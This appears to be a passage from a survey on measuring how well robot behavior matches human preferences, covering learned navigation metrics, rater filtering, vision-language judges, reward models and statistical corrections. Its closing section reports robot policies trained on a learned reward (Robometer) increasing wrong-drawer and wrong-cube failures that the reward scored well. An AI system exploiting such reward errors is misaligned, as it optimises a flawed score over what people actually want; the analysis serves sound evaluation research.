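Zhang and colleagues recommend predicting first whether someone found the robot poor, and only then how poor. They scored predictions with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions. For people not in the training data, F1 averaged 0.25 with five possible ratings and 0.62 with two. Much of that increase comes from having fewer options, since guessing between two equally common ratings would score about 0.5. In a small test with a real robot and 45 passers-by, a model trained on the virtual data scored 0.56 for competence. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social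 Navigation* reports better predictions from a model that represents causes explicitly. That model also predicts what a person perceived, which might differ from what they wanted.

### A metric learned from ratings

Zhang and colleagues predicted impressions of a few seconds at a time, whereas Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues wanted a single score that covers a whole trajectory and takes the robot's task into account. They collected 4,427 trajectories of robots moving to a goal indoors, 182 of them real and the rest simulated. Simulation let them include dangerous behavior without endangering anyone. They expanded the set to 7,472 trajectories by removing some or all of the walls.

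Raters watched a video of each trajectory together with a written context, such as a delivery in a hospital, and moved a slider between "extremely bad" and "extremely good". The context was chosen at random, so the effect of the task can be separated from that of the movement. Removing unreliable raters left 4,402 rated trajectories.

They trained a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time while keeping a running summary, to predict the slider position. At each step the network receives the robot's position, speed and acceleration, and many of the usual measures, including distances, collisions, time to collision and path efficiency. The researchers turned the written context into numbers by asking the language model Claude to rate each task on ten qualities, such as urgency, risk, and how much distance the robot should keep from people.

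The table compares the learned metric with three of the hand-written measures.

| Measure | Pearson correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 0.37 |
| Robot collided with a person | −0.39 |
| Path efficiency | 0.11 |
| Learned metric | 0.80 |

The learned metric is clearly much better than any of the three, but the comparison overstates its advantage, partly because collisions are yes-or-no events. A rare yes-or-no event can't explain much of the variation in a graded score, however much people mind it. If a tenth of the trajectories included a collision and those were the worst-rated tenth, the correlation between collisions and ratings would still be only about −0.58, assuming normally distributed ratings.

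The table also compares a combination of many measures with single measures. A fitted weighted sum would be a fairer comparison. If success and collisions were unrelated, the best weighted sum of just those two would correlate with the ratings at √(0.37² + 0.39²), or 0.54. They are presumably related, since a robot that hits someone is less likely to finish, and if the correlation between them were −0.5, the result would be 0.44. Adding distance and speed should raise it further. A weighted sum would therefore probably close part of the gap between the single measures and the combination, but only an experiment on the same ratings could show how much of the rest requires a neural network.

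The learned metric was off by an average of 0.16, on the slider's scale from 0 to 1, when predicting individual ratings it had not trained on. For the 15 control trajectories, which many people rated, it was off by only 0.07 from the average rating. Most of its error on individual ratings therefore seems to come from disagreement between raters, which no single score could predict. However, many trajectories differ only in their walls. If near-copies were in both the training and test data, the test was easier than scoring an unfamiliar robot would be.

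### Removing raters who disagree with the average

The 0.80 also depends on whose ratings Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues kept. Of the 49 participants, 34 answered all the control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. To keep a rater's answers, they required a kappa of at least 0.1 between the rater's repeated answers and at least 0.2 between the rater's answers and the average. They computed that average only from raters whose repeated answers had a kappa above 0.4.

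Of the 34 raters, eight failed the first requirement and six failed the second, yet 22 remained rather than 20. The difference would be explained if two people failed both requirements. This is plausible because someone who answers carelessly is likely to be inconsistent both with other raters and with themselves.

Three invented raters show what the rule does.

| Rater | Kappa with own earlier answers | Kappa with the average | Result |
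|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | removed for both reasons |
| Shares the usual taste but wavers | 0.15 | 0.30 | kept |
| Knows exactly what they want, which is unusual | 0.90 | 0.10 | removed |

The third rater might be someone who hates waiting for slow robots and would rather they squeezed past. By ordinary standards this rater is the most reliable of the three, and a robot working in that person's home should follow their ratings. The rule discards those ratings because it treats any large difference from the average as a sign of poor quality.

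Removing raters who disagree with the majority changes both the metric and the test of it. Suppose 18 people rate a fast, close pass 0.3 and six rate it 0.9. The average is 0.45, but without the six it is 0.3, and a metric trained on the remaining ratings will score the pass lower. The test ratings come from the same 18 people, so the metric will also look more accurate than if the six had been included.

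The researchers had good reason not to rely on self-consistency alone, since with only five repeated questions, one slip can change a rater's kappa a lot. They have published the ratings, so others can check whether the excluded raters agreed with one another. If so, those raters probably shared a preference. A safer rule for personalized robots would be to ask more repeated questions and keep everyone who answers them consistently.

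### The fire extinguisher and the fragile load

To test whether the learned metric took context into account, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues simulated a robot passing people at four speeds, along 101 paths that swung out by different amounts. They scored the same movements under different task descriptions, such as a restaurant robot looking for an extinguisher after detecting a fire, or a hospital robot delivering fragile objects.

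For the fire, the slowest robot scored close to zero on every path, and passing close to people lowered the score less than in other contexts. For the fragile objects, the fastest robot lost more points, and so did paths close to people. These are the network's scores, not new human ratings, and they rely partly on Claude's estimate of how much distance each task requires. But the network learned from people's ratings how much weight to give that estimate, and the results match common sense. Francis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor and politeness matters less than arriving.

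A fixed distance limit gives a trajectory the same score regardless of the robot's task. A limit strict enough for a robot carrying a fragile load penalizes one that hurries past people to reach a fire extinguisher, while a limit loose enough for that emergency lets a hospital robot brush past patients. Almost any limit is wrong for a robot that hands someone a mug, because it has to enter the person's space.

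The same problem can make a useful measure look worthless. Suppose people watch the same close and wide passes in both contexts. They prefer the wide passes for the fragile load, and they prefer the close, direct ones just as strongly for the fire. Distance then strongly predicts the ratings within each context, but its correlation with all the ratings combined is zero. Something similar may explain the 0.11 for path efficiency, which people might value in an emergency and hardly notice in an office.

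A plain weighted sum also has this weakness, since it gives distance the same weight in every task. It would need extra terms, such as distance multiplied by urgency, to let the weight change. Francis and colleagues recommend setting each measure's limits to suit the context and reporting them. This works when a benchmark has a few known tasks, but someone still has to choose the limits for each task, and ratings from one task are poor evidence for the limits in another.

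## Vision-language judges and reward models compared with people

Vision-language judges and embodied reward models take the instruction as input, so they could adapt their standard to the task, which a fixed distance limit cannot do. They also work from video, so they could score real robots as well as simulated ones. Both features make them look well suited to scoring preferences, but only if people agree with their scores.

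### From video to score

These models usually receive the instruction and a sample of frames from the rollout, but their outputs differ. RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues trained, scores the whole rollout from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). GVL, a method of prompting a general model, returns a completion percentage for each frame, and these percentages form a progress curve. *R2S-Eval* chooses between two videos in two steps. The model first describes each video separately, covering smoothness, continuity, task completion and use of force. It then compares the descriptions and answers "A" or "B" without receiving the videos again, so details missing from the descriptions can't affect the choice.

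To compare a progress curve with a rating, researchers have to reduce the curve to a single number, and how they do so can change which robot ranks higher, even when every frame is scored correctly. Suppose a robot quickly puts a mug on a plate and then knocks it off, and a model correctly scores five frames at 40, 80, 100, 100 and 0. A slower, more careful robot gets 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The first robot ranks higher by the sum of its scores (320 to 300) but lower by its final score (0 to 100). Tian, Wu and Bajcsy use the sum, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the final value, and *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages the last 30% of frames.

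### Scores that rise with time

Developers often test progress curves with value-order correlation, which requires no human judgments. They run the model on videos of experts completing a task and check whether its scores rise from start to finish:

$$\text{VOC} = \text{corr}\big((v_1, v_2, \dots, v_T),\ (1, 2, \dots, T)\big)$$

Here $v_t$ is the score of frame $t$, and $T$ is the number of frames. If a model scores five frames at 10, 30, 20, 60 and 90, the second and third are in the wrong order, and Spearman's correlation is 0.9. Some papers use Pearson's correlation instead.

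A program that ignored the images and returned $t/T$, the share of the video that had played, would get a perfect 1. It would also give every rollout the same final score, including one in which the robot smashed the mug. GVL shuffles the frames, which rules out this shortcut. But a model can still put the stages of a task in order without detecting how well the robot carried them out, and videos of experts don't test whether it can detect this.

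Liang and colleagues show that the two abilities have little to do with each other. They trained three versions of Robometer, a reward model based on Qwen3-VL-4B, and tested them in March 2026 on new rollouts from three universities. They measured value-order correlation and whether the final scores correctly ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task.

| What the model trained on | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau with the order of quality |
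|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful videos | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus comparisons between videos | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first version ordered about 66% of pairs correctly and the third 82%, counting ties as half right, but the value-order correlation hardly changed. On a dataset of robot failures, value-order correlation and tau rank two models in opposite orders. Qwen3-VL-4B, after full training on that dataset, had a correlation of 0.73 and a tau of 0.10. Robometer, which had not trained on it, had a correlation of 0.65 and a tau of 0.44.

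*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses rollouts designed to expose this problem. It includes recordings of robots that corrected an error, tried and failed to correct it, or carried on regardless. In October 2026, the team reported that models with strong forward-progress scores could still respond poorly when a robot undid its own work. Even models that estimated progress well had trouble recognizing a successful recovery. Annotators marked when each error and recovery happened but did not rate the rollouts, so the benchmark tests whether models detect these events, not whether people would agree with their overall ratings.

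### Three reward models on RoboArena's rollouts

Tian and colleagues made a direct comparison with people in June 2026, using the scores of RoboArena's evaluators. They tested three models:

- ReWiND learns from expert videos, with $t/T$ as the target score for each frame, and from artificially spoiled copies, with a target of zero.
- GVL used GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict rewards. It received three camera views and a picture of the goal, taken from the end of a successful rollout.

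The test covered 723 tasks, each with two to six rollouts. On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked between 72% and 77% of pairs in the same order as the evaluators. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and for pouring. On the 47 tool-use tasks, it was between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to harder tasks depending more on fine details of execution. This is plausible, but the rollouts may also have been closer in quality. If most attempts at using a tool failed, many pairs would have scores like 5 and 10, which a second evaluator might well reverse. If two evaluators agreed on only 70% of these pairs, even a perfect model would match either one only about 82% of the time, and 62% would look less poor. The figures for tool use are also imprecise. If there were three pairs per task, the 95% confidence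 interval for 62% would be about 54% to 70%, or wider if a model tends to get all the pairs in a task right or all of them wrong.

The evaluators' scores also measure how far the robot got, so these accuracies are weak evidence of whether the models detect rough or careless behavior. Two examples in the paper address that more directly. In one, the researchers' own robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and "carefully put it on the table without colliding with the bowl". It lifted the lid, knocked it into the bowl and continued toward the table. All three models gave it high scores, which kept rising during the collision. In the other, a robot pouring nuts from a red cup onto a plate spilled some outside the plate, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

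The lid example is especially worrying because the user had stated the preference explicitly. GVL's prompt also instructed GPT-5 to give low scores for undesired actions and allowed a zero for clear safety violations. But it had GPT-5 score each frame independently, and a frame from after the collision can show a displaced bowl but not the lid hitting it. That may explain part of the failure, but it can't explain the nuts example, because the nuts stay on the table in plain view. ReWiND's errors are less surprising, since it was trained to raise the score as an expert's video goes on.

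These two selected examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. To estimate the rate, people would need to mark harmful events in a large sample of rollouts, and researchers could then check how often the score fell afterwards.

### Adding failures to the prompt

Tian and colleagues tried to improve GVL by including examples of failure in the prompt. Descriptions of the failures alone, which a language model distilled from the evaluators' comments, made little or no difference. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place, but didn't help with tool use. Adding a score for each moment of the failed rollout improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. Tian and colleagues don't specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points.

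GPT-5, rather than a person, scored those moments. It scored each pair of rollouts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores whose totals matched the evaluator's preference. Random guessing would produce at least one match in ten attempts for all but about one pair in a thousand. This selection ensures that the rollout the evaluator liked less has the lower total, but not that its score drops at the right moment. The moment-by-moment scores did help with timing in one published example. When the robot dropped a black wiper, GVL's score fell sharply only if the prompt included them.

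The examples came from the same tasks as the test, which makes the improvement hard to generalize. Tian and colleagues say they removed from the test the rollouts that supplied Dopamine's goal pictures, but they don't mention doing the same for the failure examples. If the same rollouts appeared in both the prompt and the test, GPT-5 had part of the answer. Even if they didn't, the result shows only that knowing how robots fail at a particular task helps. That could still be useful for a benchmark with fixed tasks, where people could judge the first few rollouts and researchers could add the failures to the prompt for the rest.

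Tian and colleagues believe that reward models give scores that are too high because their training data contain few failures. Robometer's results partly support this, since adding failed rollouts raised its tau from 0.54 to 0.64. But the bigger increase, from 0.31 to 0.54, came from training the model to compare videos. Instead of real failures, this training used videos that ran partly backwards and videos paired with the wrong instruction. On simulated LIBERO tasks, failures contributed more than comparisons did, so which helps more seems to depend on the data.

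Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that artificial failures are a poor substitute for real ones. They made failures by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out. Adding these to the training of their 4-billion-parameter model reduced its average error across their benchmark from 1.45 to 0.85 points on the five-point scale, but the same two methods produced many of the benchmark's test items. On RoboArena's real rollouts, the error was 0.80 without the artificial failures and 0.81 with them. The underlying model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had an error of 0.93 on those rollouts before any of this training, so most of the error remained even after training on thousands of similar real rollouts.

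The gap may also arise because the models lack information. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these rollouts without force or touch measurements, but RoboArena's evaluators stood next to the robot, where they could hear a lid hit a bowl and look from a better angle. GVL received only shuffled still images. Asking other people to score those same images would show how much of the gap comes from the missing information and how much from the model.

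### Matching rankings in RobotArena ∞

Jangir and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about vision-language judges. They converted videos of real robots into simulated scenes, ran six policies in them, and collected 8,749 pairwise preferences from online workers. To qualify, workers had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly, and before each choice they described what each robot had done. Separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the policies' progress. In the 70 scenes based on the Bridge dataset, Gemini's scores ranked the policies in the same order as the workers' choices did when fitted with the Bradley-Terry model.

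The "perfect agreement" that Jangir and colleagues report is agreement on the order of six averages. Gemini also had more information than a video provides, because its prompt included the objects' positions, what was touching what, and the robot's movements so far, all from the simulator. Its scores for individual rollouts correlated positively with human scores whether it received images or simulator data, but the correlation was stronger when it received the states of both the robot and the objects. That information isn't available in a real kitchen, so the result may not hold for ordinary video.

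The judge's standard was also lenient about side effects. Its prompt called for a lower score if the robot severely damaged other objects, but included the line "minor disturbance is acceptable and can be ignored". A judge that followed this instruction could overlook a light knock on a bowl that the user had asked the robot to avoid.

A high success score can also result from an accident. In scenes based on a different dataset, RH20T, the paper's appendix reports that a policy called Octo scored much higher than the others because it slowly lowered its arm onto the workbench and the target object happened to be in the way. The main text instead lists RoboVLM as the best policy in those scenes, with a score of 19.05%, so it isn't clear how much the accident affected the ranking. The human comparisons didn't cover these scenes. Some people might have accepted Octo's result as a success, but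 it would be a poor reason to expect Octo to succeed if the object were moved.

### How both results can be right

Tian and colleagues measured agreement on individual pairs of rollouts, while Jangir and colleagues' main result measures agreement on whole policies, where many errors can cancel out. Suppose people prefer policy A to policy B in 70% of comparisons, and a judge matches their choice 75% of the time, whichever policy they prefer. The judge then picks A in 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%, of comparisons. If the 8,749 comparisons were spread evenly over the 15 possible pairs of policies, each pair would have about 583, enough that the judge would almost certainly rank A above B despite being wrong about a quarter of the time.

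A judge that matched people only 55% of the time would pick A in 52% of comparisons. Over 583 comparisons, it would have about a one in six chance of ranking B above A overall. An accuracy like the one Tian and colleagues found on pick-and-place is therefore enough to rank policies that differ clearly, but the lower accuracy they found on tool use may not be. Jangir and colleagues' tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, are also more like pick-and-place than tool use.

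This calculation assumes that the judge's errors don't favor either policy. If they do, more rollouts could make a wrong ranking look more certain.

### Pairwise judges and newer models

*R2S-Eval* (September 2026) reports the best published agreement on individual pairs. It compared eight open models from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Gemma 3 families with the majority choice of three annotators. On 200 pairs from LIBERO, agreement ranged from 78% for Gemma 3 4B to 87% for Qwen3-VL-32B and averaged 83%. On 200 pairs from a simulator matched to a real robot, it ranged from 88.5% to 93% and averaged about 91%.

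Some of those pairs were easy, since 67 of each 200 contrasted a success with a failure. The paper doesn't report these separately, but the totals imply that the average judge on LIBERO matched the majority on at least about 74% of the pairs with the same outcome. That figure assumes the judge got all 67 easy pairs right, and it would be higher if the judge missed any. This is good evidence that the judges can detect differences in quality that a success rate doesn't measure.

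People still agreed with one another more closely than the judges agreed with them. The annotators were unanimous 78.5% of the time on LIBERO, so each matched the majority about 93% of the time on average. That figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority, but it is ten points above the average judge's. In the matched simulator, the gap was only about two points.

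Qwen3-VL-32B was the best judge on LIBERO, but in the SPECTRA study its scores were almost unrelated to human ratings of successful rollouts. Differences between the tests could explain this. Genua and colleagues' raters had to distinguish small misalignments, while one of the published *R2S-Eval* pairs contrasts a smooth placement with one that needed a second grasp. Choosing the better of two rollouts may also be easier than scoring each one. *R2S-Eval* gave its annotators and models almost the same instructions, with the same four criteria, so their agreement concerns smooth, continuous and well-controlled motion, not what a particular user asked for.

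When *R2S-Eval* reversed the order of the two descriptions, the models kept the same preference in 91.5% of cases. When the rollouts were nearly tied, the models tended to choose whichever description came first. Randomizing the order prevents this bias from favoring one policy, but it doesn't make the individual choices more reliable. The test also reused the same descriptions, so it didn't measure whether a model would describe the same video differently a second time.

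Newer or larger models are not always closer to people. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published the average errors of 22 models on a five-point progress scale, including these:

| Model | Average error on RoboArena rollouts | Average error on other rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.90 |
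| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.23 | 0.83 |

The RoboArena column is the better test, because evaluators scored those rollouts themselves. For the other columns, a person only confirmed a label that the researchers had already assigned. On RoboArena, GPT-5 was less accurate than GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. A model that consistently scores too high could still rank the rollouts correctly. RoboReward had the advantage of training on other RoboArena rollouts, although not on the same tasks.

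Models have changed a great deal since then, but tests of the newest ones don't always involve robot behavior. *R³* (August 2026), a study on training robots to reason in words, compared three judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 written responses. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the majority on 93, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 91 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 90, while the individual annotators averaged 94.7. Qwen3.5's one clear fault was that it occasionally confused a red pentagon with a red moon. The judges were grading text, which is a different problem from detecting that a robot has put a mug down too hard.

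## Fitting metrics to human ratings and correcting their errors

Researchers can use human ratings to reduce the effect of a metric's errors in two ways. They can fit the metric to the ratings by adjusting its thresholds, weights or network. Or they can leave the metric unchanged, estimate its average error from a small sample of ratings, and correct the final result. Fitting can make the metric more accurate on individual rollouts, whereas the correction only improves averages.

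### Setting a threshold

To find out how close a robot can comfortably pass, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk past a humanoid robot at nine distances from 50 to 130 cm. After each pass, the participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7. The researchers then fitted a curve to the ratings:

$$C(d) = 1 + a\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

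Here $C$ is comfort, $d$ is the distance between the centers of the robot and the person, $a$ sets the highest comfort the curve can reach, and $\sigma$ sets how slowly comfort rises with distance. The curve gives a distance threshold for any chosen minimum comfort. A minimum of 6 gives 80 cm, but Neggers and colleagues say they chose 6 arbitrarily. A minimum of 5 would give 61 cm, and 6.5 would give 100 cm.

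The order of the passes also affected the result. Every participant experienced increasing distances first and then decreasing ones, and comfort was higher in the first half. The fitted comfort curve reaches 6 at 69 cm for increasing distances and at 90 cm for decreasing ones. Someone who has just had a robot pass at 50 cm may find 70 cm generous, but growing tired of the experiment could also have lowered comfort in the second half. Randomizing the order would keep such effects from favoring particular distances.

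A threshold can also come from people's behavior. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had 41 seated people click a mouse to stop an approaching humanoid at the limit of what felt comfortable. They set the boundary at the distance that would satisfy 80% of people. This replaces the arbitrary comfort score with a decision about how many people the robot may bother, which is easier to discuss.

The 80% boundary was 0.88 meters when the robot's arms hung down and 1.47 meters when they pointed straight ahead. If a benchmark used 0.88 meters for both postures, it would accept a robot 1.10 meters away with its arms pointing ahead, although about 36% of people would already have stopped it. Arm length explains part of the difference, because Gao and colleagues measured from the robot's center. The boundaries are also imprecise, because only about eight of the 41 people lie beyond each one.

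A plausible threshold can predict ratings badly. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* tested a threshold of 1 meter on 145 hallway encounters with a fast robot, counting ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as comfortable. The table compares this threshold with a combination of six measures and a program that always predicts "comfortable".

| Rule | Correct | False approvals | False rejections | Cohen's kappa |
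|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "comfortable" | 95 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot stayed at least 1 m away | 82 | 15 | 48 | 0.17 |
| Six weighted measures | 96 | 18 | 31 | 0.30 |

The distance rule is right less often than the program that ignores the robot. It flags 35 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters, but also half of the comfortable ones.

### Weighting several measures

The six measures include speed, minimum distance and time to collision. The researchers divided each measure into ranges, gave each range 0, 1 or 2 points, and predicted comfort when the total reached 4. They made 23 choices about the points by looking at plots of ratings from 32 people, then tested the rule on the same data. They acknowledge that a rigorous test would need separate data. The kappa of 0.30 is probably optimistic.

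Regression calculates the weights from human ratings rather than leaving people to set them by hand. In its simplest form, it finds the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the weighted sum of the measures and the ratings. In Eval-Actions, fitted weights matched experts considerably better than hand-set ones.

The weights are unreliable when the measures vary together. If every fast robot in the data also passed close to people, a formula that penalizes only speed would predict the ratings as well as one that penalizes only closeness. But the two formulas would give different scores to a new policy that moves fast and keeps its distance. More ratings of the same policies wouldn't show which formula is better, so the data need to include rollouts in which speed and distance vary separately.

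A weighted sum, like the scores in Assistax, lets good behavior in one respect make up for bad behavior in another, so a serious fault such as a collision may need its own rule.

### Training on scores or choices

A neural network can learn more complicated relationships than a weighted sum can. Training on scores adjusts the network until its output is close to people's ratings, as Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues did for navigation. Training on pairwise preferences usually applies the Bradley-Terry model to individual rollouts:

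$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

$R$ is the network's score for a rollout, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Neither the choices nor the resulting scores show whether either rollout is acceptable, which is a reason to train on ratings as well. Robometer similarly combines comparisons with progress labels.

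Fitting a network takes more data than fitting a threshold, and according to *GIFT* (2026), rewards learned from limited data often overfit to surface correlations. For example, if the rollouts people liked happened to use a red mug, the network might learn to reward red mugs.

### The learned critic of LIBERO-Elegant

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Success*, reduced labeling by having people judge only the moments that matter most. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Elegant, has eight tasks, each with an added requirement, such as centering a bowl on a plate or holding a ketchup bottle until it is inside a basket. They started with 327 demonstrations that all completed the task. Annotators found the moment when the requirement applied and marked whether the robot met it. The robot met it in 148 demonstrations, each of which has one rewarded window of 25 frames.

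The researchers then trained a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation. They used a form of reinforcement learning that learns from recorded data and avoids overrating actions absent from the data. While the robot works, the critic scores each action the policy proposes. If the score differs sharply from its recent average, the system samples several alternative actions and executes the highest-scoring one.

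With one policy, SmolVLA, this raised the share of rollouts that completed the task and met the requirement from 49.8% to 67.2%. A critic trained only on task success reached 56.8%, so the more detailed labels accounted for 10.4 of the 17.4 percentage points gained. This comparison somewhat overstates the labels' benefit, because every demonstration succeeded and task success therefore couldn't distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones.

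A critic trained on putting three grocery items in a basket also raised the rate for four other items from 53.0% to 68.6%. The requirement was the same for all seven items, so the critic was applying a preference it had already learned, but to new objects.

In simulation, the final score comes from predicates that encode the same requirements as the annotations, such as whether the bowl is close enough to the plate's center. The improvement shows that the critic learned these requirements. To find out whether people also prefer the resulting behavior, Mao and colleagues would have to show them rollouts with and without the critic and ask which they like better.

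### Adapting a metric to one user

One user rarely provides enough ratings to train a network. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes separate models for each user as highly unstable when the labels are few and noisy. Its method instead trains an encoder on recordings from all users to turn states and actions into useful features. It then keeps the encoder fixed and fits a small decoder for each cluster of users to turn those features into rewards. *StARS* (2026) takes a related approach from recommender systems, combining one person's limited feedback with patterns shared across users and situations to infer what that person wants.

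A simpler calculation shows why sharing helps. Suppose people want a robot to stay 80 cm away on average, and Ana's answers average 120 cm. A sensible estimate of her preference lies between the two:

$$\hat{d} = 80 + \frac{n}{n+k}\,(120 - 80)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers Ana has given, and $k$ is the variance of the error in one answer divided by the variance of preferences between people. If $k$ is 1, the estimate is 100 cm after one answer and 112 cm after four. The group's average limits the effect of one careless answer on the robot's estimate, and it counts for less as Ana answers more questions.

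People with unusual preferences wait longest for a suitable metric. If Ana matches none of the clusters, a decoder fitted to the nearest one may never give her what she wants. Her adapted metric should therefore predict her later choices better than the general metric does.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference leaves the metric unchanged and uses a random sample of human labels to correct its average:

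$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j)$$

The first term is the metric's average score on $N$ rollouts. The second is the average difference between the human label $h_j$ and the metric's score $m_j$ on $n$ separately labeled rollouts of the same policy.

In an invented example, a metric approves 70% of 1,000 rollouts. On another 100 rollouts that people also rated, the metric approves 68 and people approve 55, with 16 false approvals and 3 false rejections by the metric. The metric therefore overstates the approval rate by 13 percentage points on the rated rollouts, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected rate of 57%.

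The standard error follows from the variances of the two terms:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(m)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-m)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21}{1000} + \frac{0.173}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

The 0.173 is the variance of a difference that is −1 for 16 rollouts, 1 for 3 and 0 for the other 81. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 55% with a standard error of 5.0 points, so adding the metric reduces the standard error by only 0.6 points. About 28 more human labels would reduce it as much as the metric's 1,000 scores do.

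The gain is small because the metric disagrees with people on 19% of the labeled rollouts, and 100 labels aren't enough to measure its average error precisely. Running more rollouts barely helps, since even a million would leave a standard error of 4.2 points.

A more accurate metric helps much more. If it made only three errors in each direction, the standard error would be about 2.9 points, which would take around 290 labels to reach with human labels alone. If the metric instead disagreed with people on about a quarter of the rollouts, the formula would do no better than human labels alone.

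The number of labels needed depends on how much the error varies, not on how large it is. A graded score that was always exactly 13 points too high would need almost no labels to correct. Researchers can also reduce the influence of a noisy metric by multiplying its scores by a constant in both terms. In the example, a factor of 0.6 would lower the standard error to 4.0 points.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to robots with a system called SureSim. SureSim uses trials on a real robot to correct simulated results, rather than human ratings to correct a metric, but the calculation is the same. One experiment tested how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. The real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and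 in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval was 16 points wide, compared with 18.7 for the real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval this narrow without simulation.

For another policy, π0, a correlation of 0.59 reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. When the researchers left out the starting position that π0 found hardest, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of trials. π0 did well from the other positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences between them. As robots improve, a metric that mainly separates successes from failures would probably lose its value in the same way.

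The correction applies only to the average. The 16 false approvals remain, so the metric is no safer as a filter for training data or as a reward. The labeled rollouts also have to be a random sample from the policy under evaluation. If people label only rollouts from policy A, and policy B fails in ways the metric misses more often, applying A's correction to B will make B look better than it is.

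### What the test has to hold out

A fitted metric should predict ratings it was not trained on, but testing it on a random tenth of the ratings is a weak check, because the same raters, tasks and policies will usually appear in both the training and test data. A network could do well by learning that people give pouring tasks low ratings, or by recognizing the style of a policy they dislike.

Holding out raters tests whether the metric predicts the judgments of people outside the original panel. For example, *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a study of language models, holds out whole users. It adapts its model to each of them using some of their comparisons (up to 50 in one dataset), then tests it on the rest of their choices.

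Holding out tasks tests whether the metric captures something more general than which objects belong where. The held-out tasks should differ from those used to fit the metric in the same ways that future tasks will. For example, the grocery items in LIBERO-Elegant are a fair test of whether the metric works for other groceries, but not of whether it works for washing dishes.

Researchers are most likely to forget to hold out policies, because a benchmark may have thousands of rollouts but only five policies. Fitting the metric to four policies and testing it on the fifth, for each policy in turn, gives five results. Their spread is a better guide to performance on a sixth policy than the number of rollouts. Researchers should first hold out raters, tasks and policies separately to find where agreement drops, then hold out all three together to estimate how well the metric will work in another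 laboratory.

Any choice made after looking at the ratings is part of the fitting, including which measures to use and where to set a threshold. Calculations of confidence intervals should also keep each participant's answers together, as Gao and colleagues did by resampling whole participants.

### When policies train on the metric

Even a metric that passes these tests can stop matching human judgment once a policy is trained on it. Training favors behavior that scores well, including behavior that does so because the metric is wrong. The held-out policies were not trained on the metric, so they may have exposed few of these errors.

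The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how this happens. Before training, their policy opened the requested drawer in 17.2% of rollouts and opened only the wrong drawer in 14.1%. After training on Robometer's scores, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, and the latter change was within the margin of error.

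Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, counting ties as half. But most failures were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved little. For wrong-drawer failures, the figure was only 54%, barely better than guessing.

Training then increased those failures from about 17% of all failures to 34%. Even if Robometer scored each type of outcome as before, this change alone would reduce its overall figure from 85% to about 79%.

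The same thing happened on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer in simulation. In one arrangement of a stacking task, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 69% of rollouts, up from 20%.

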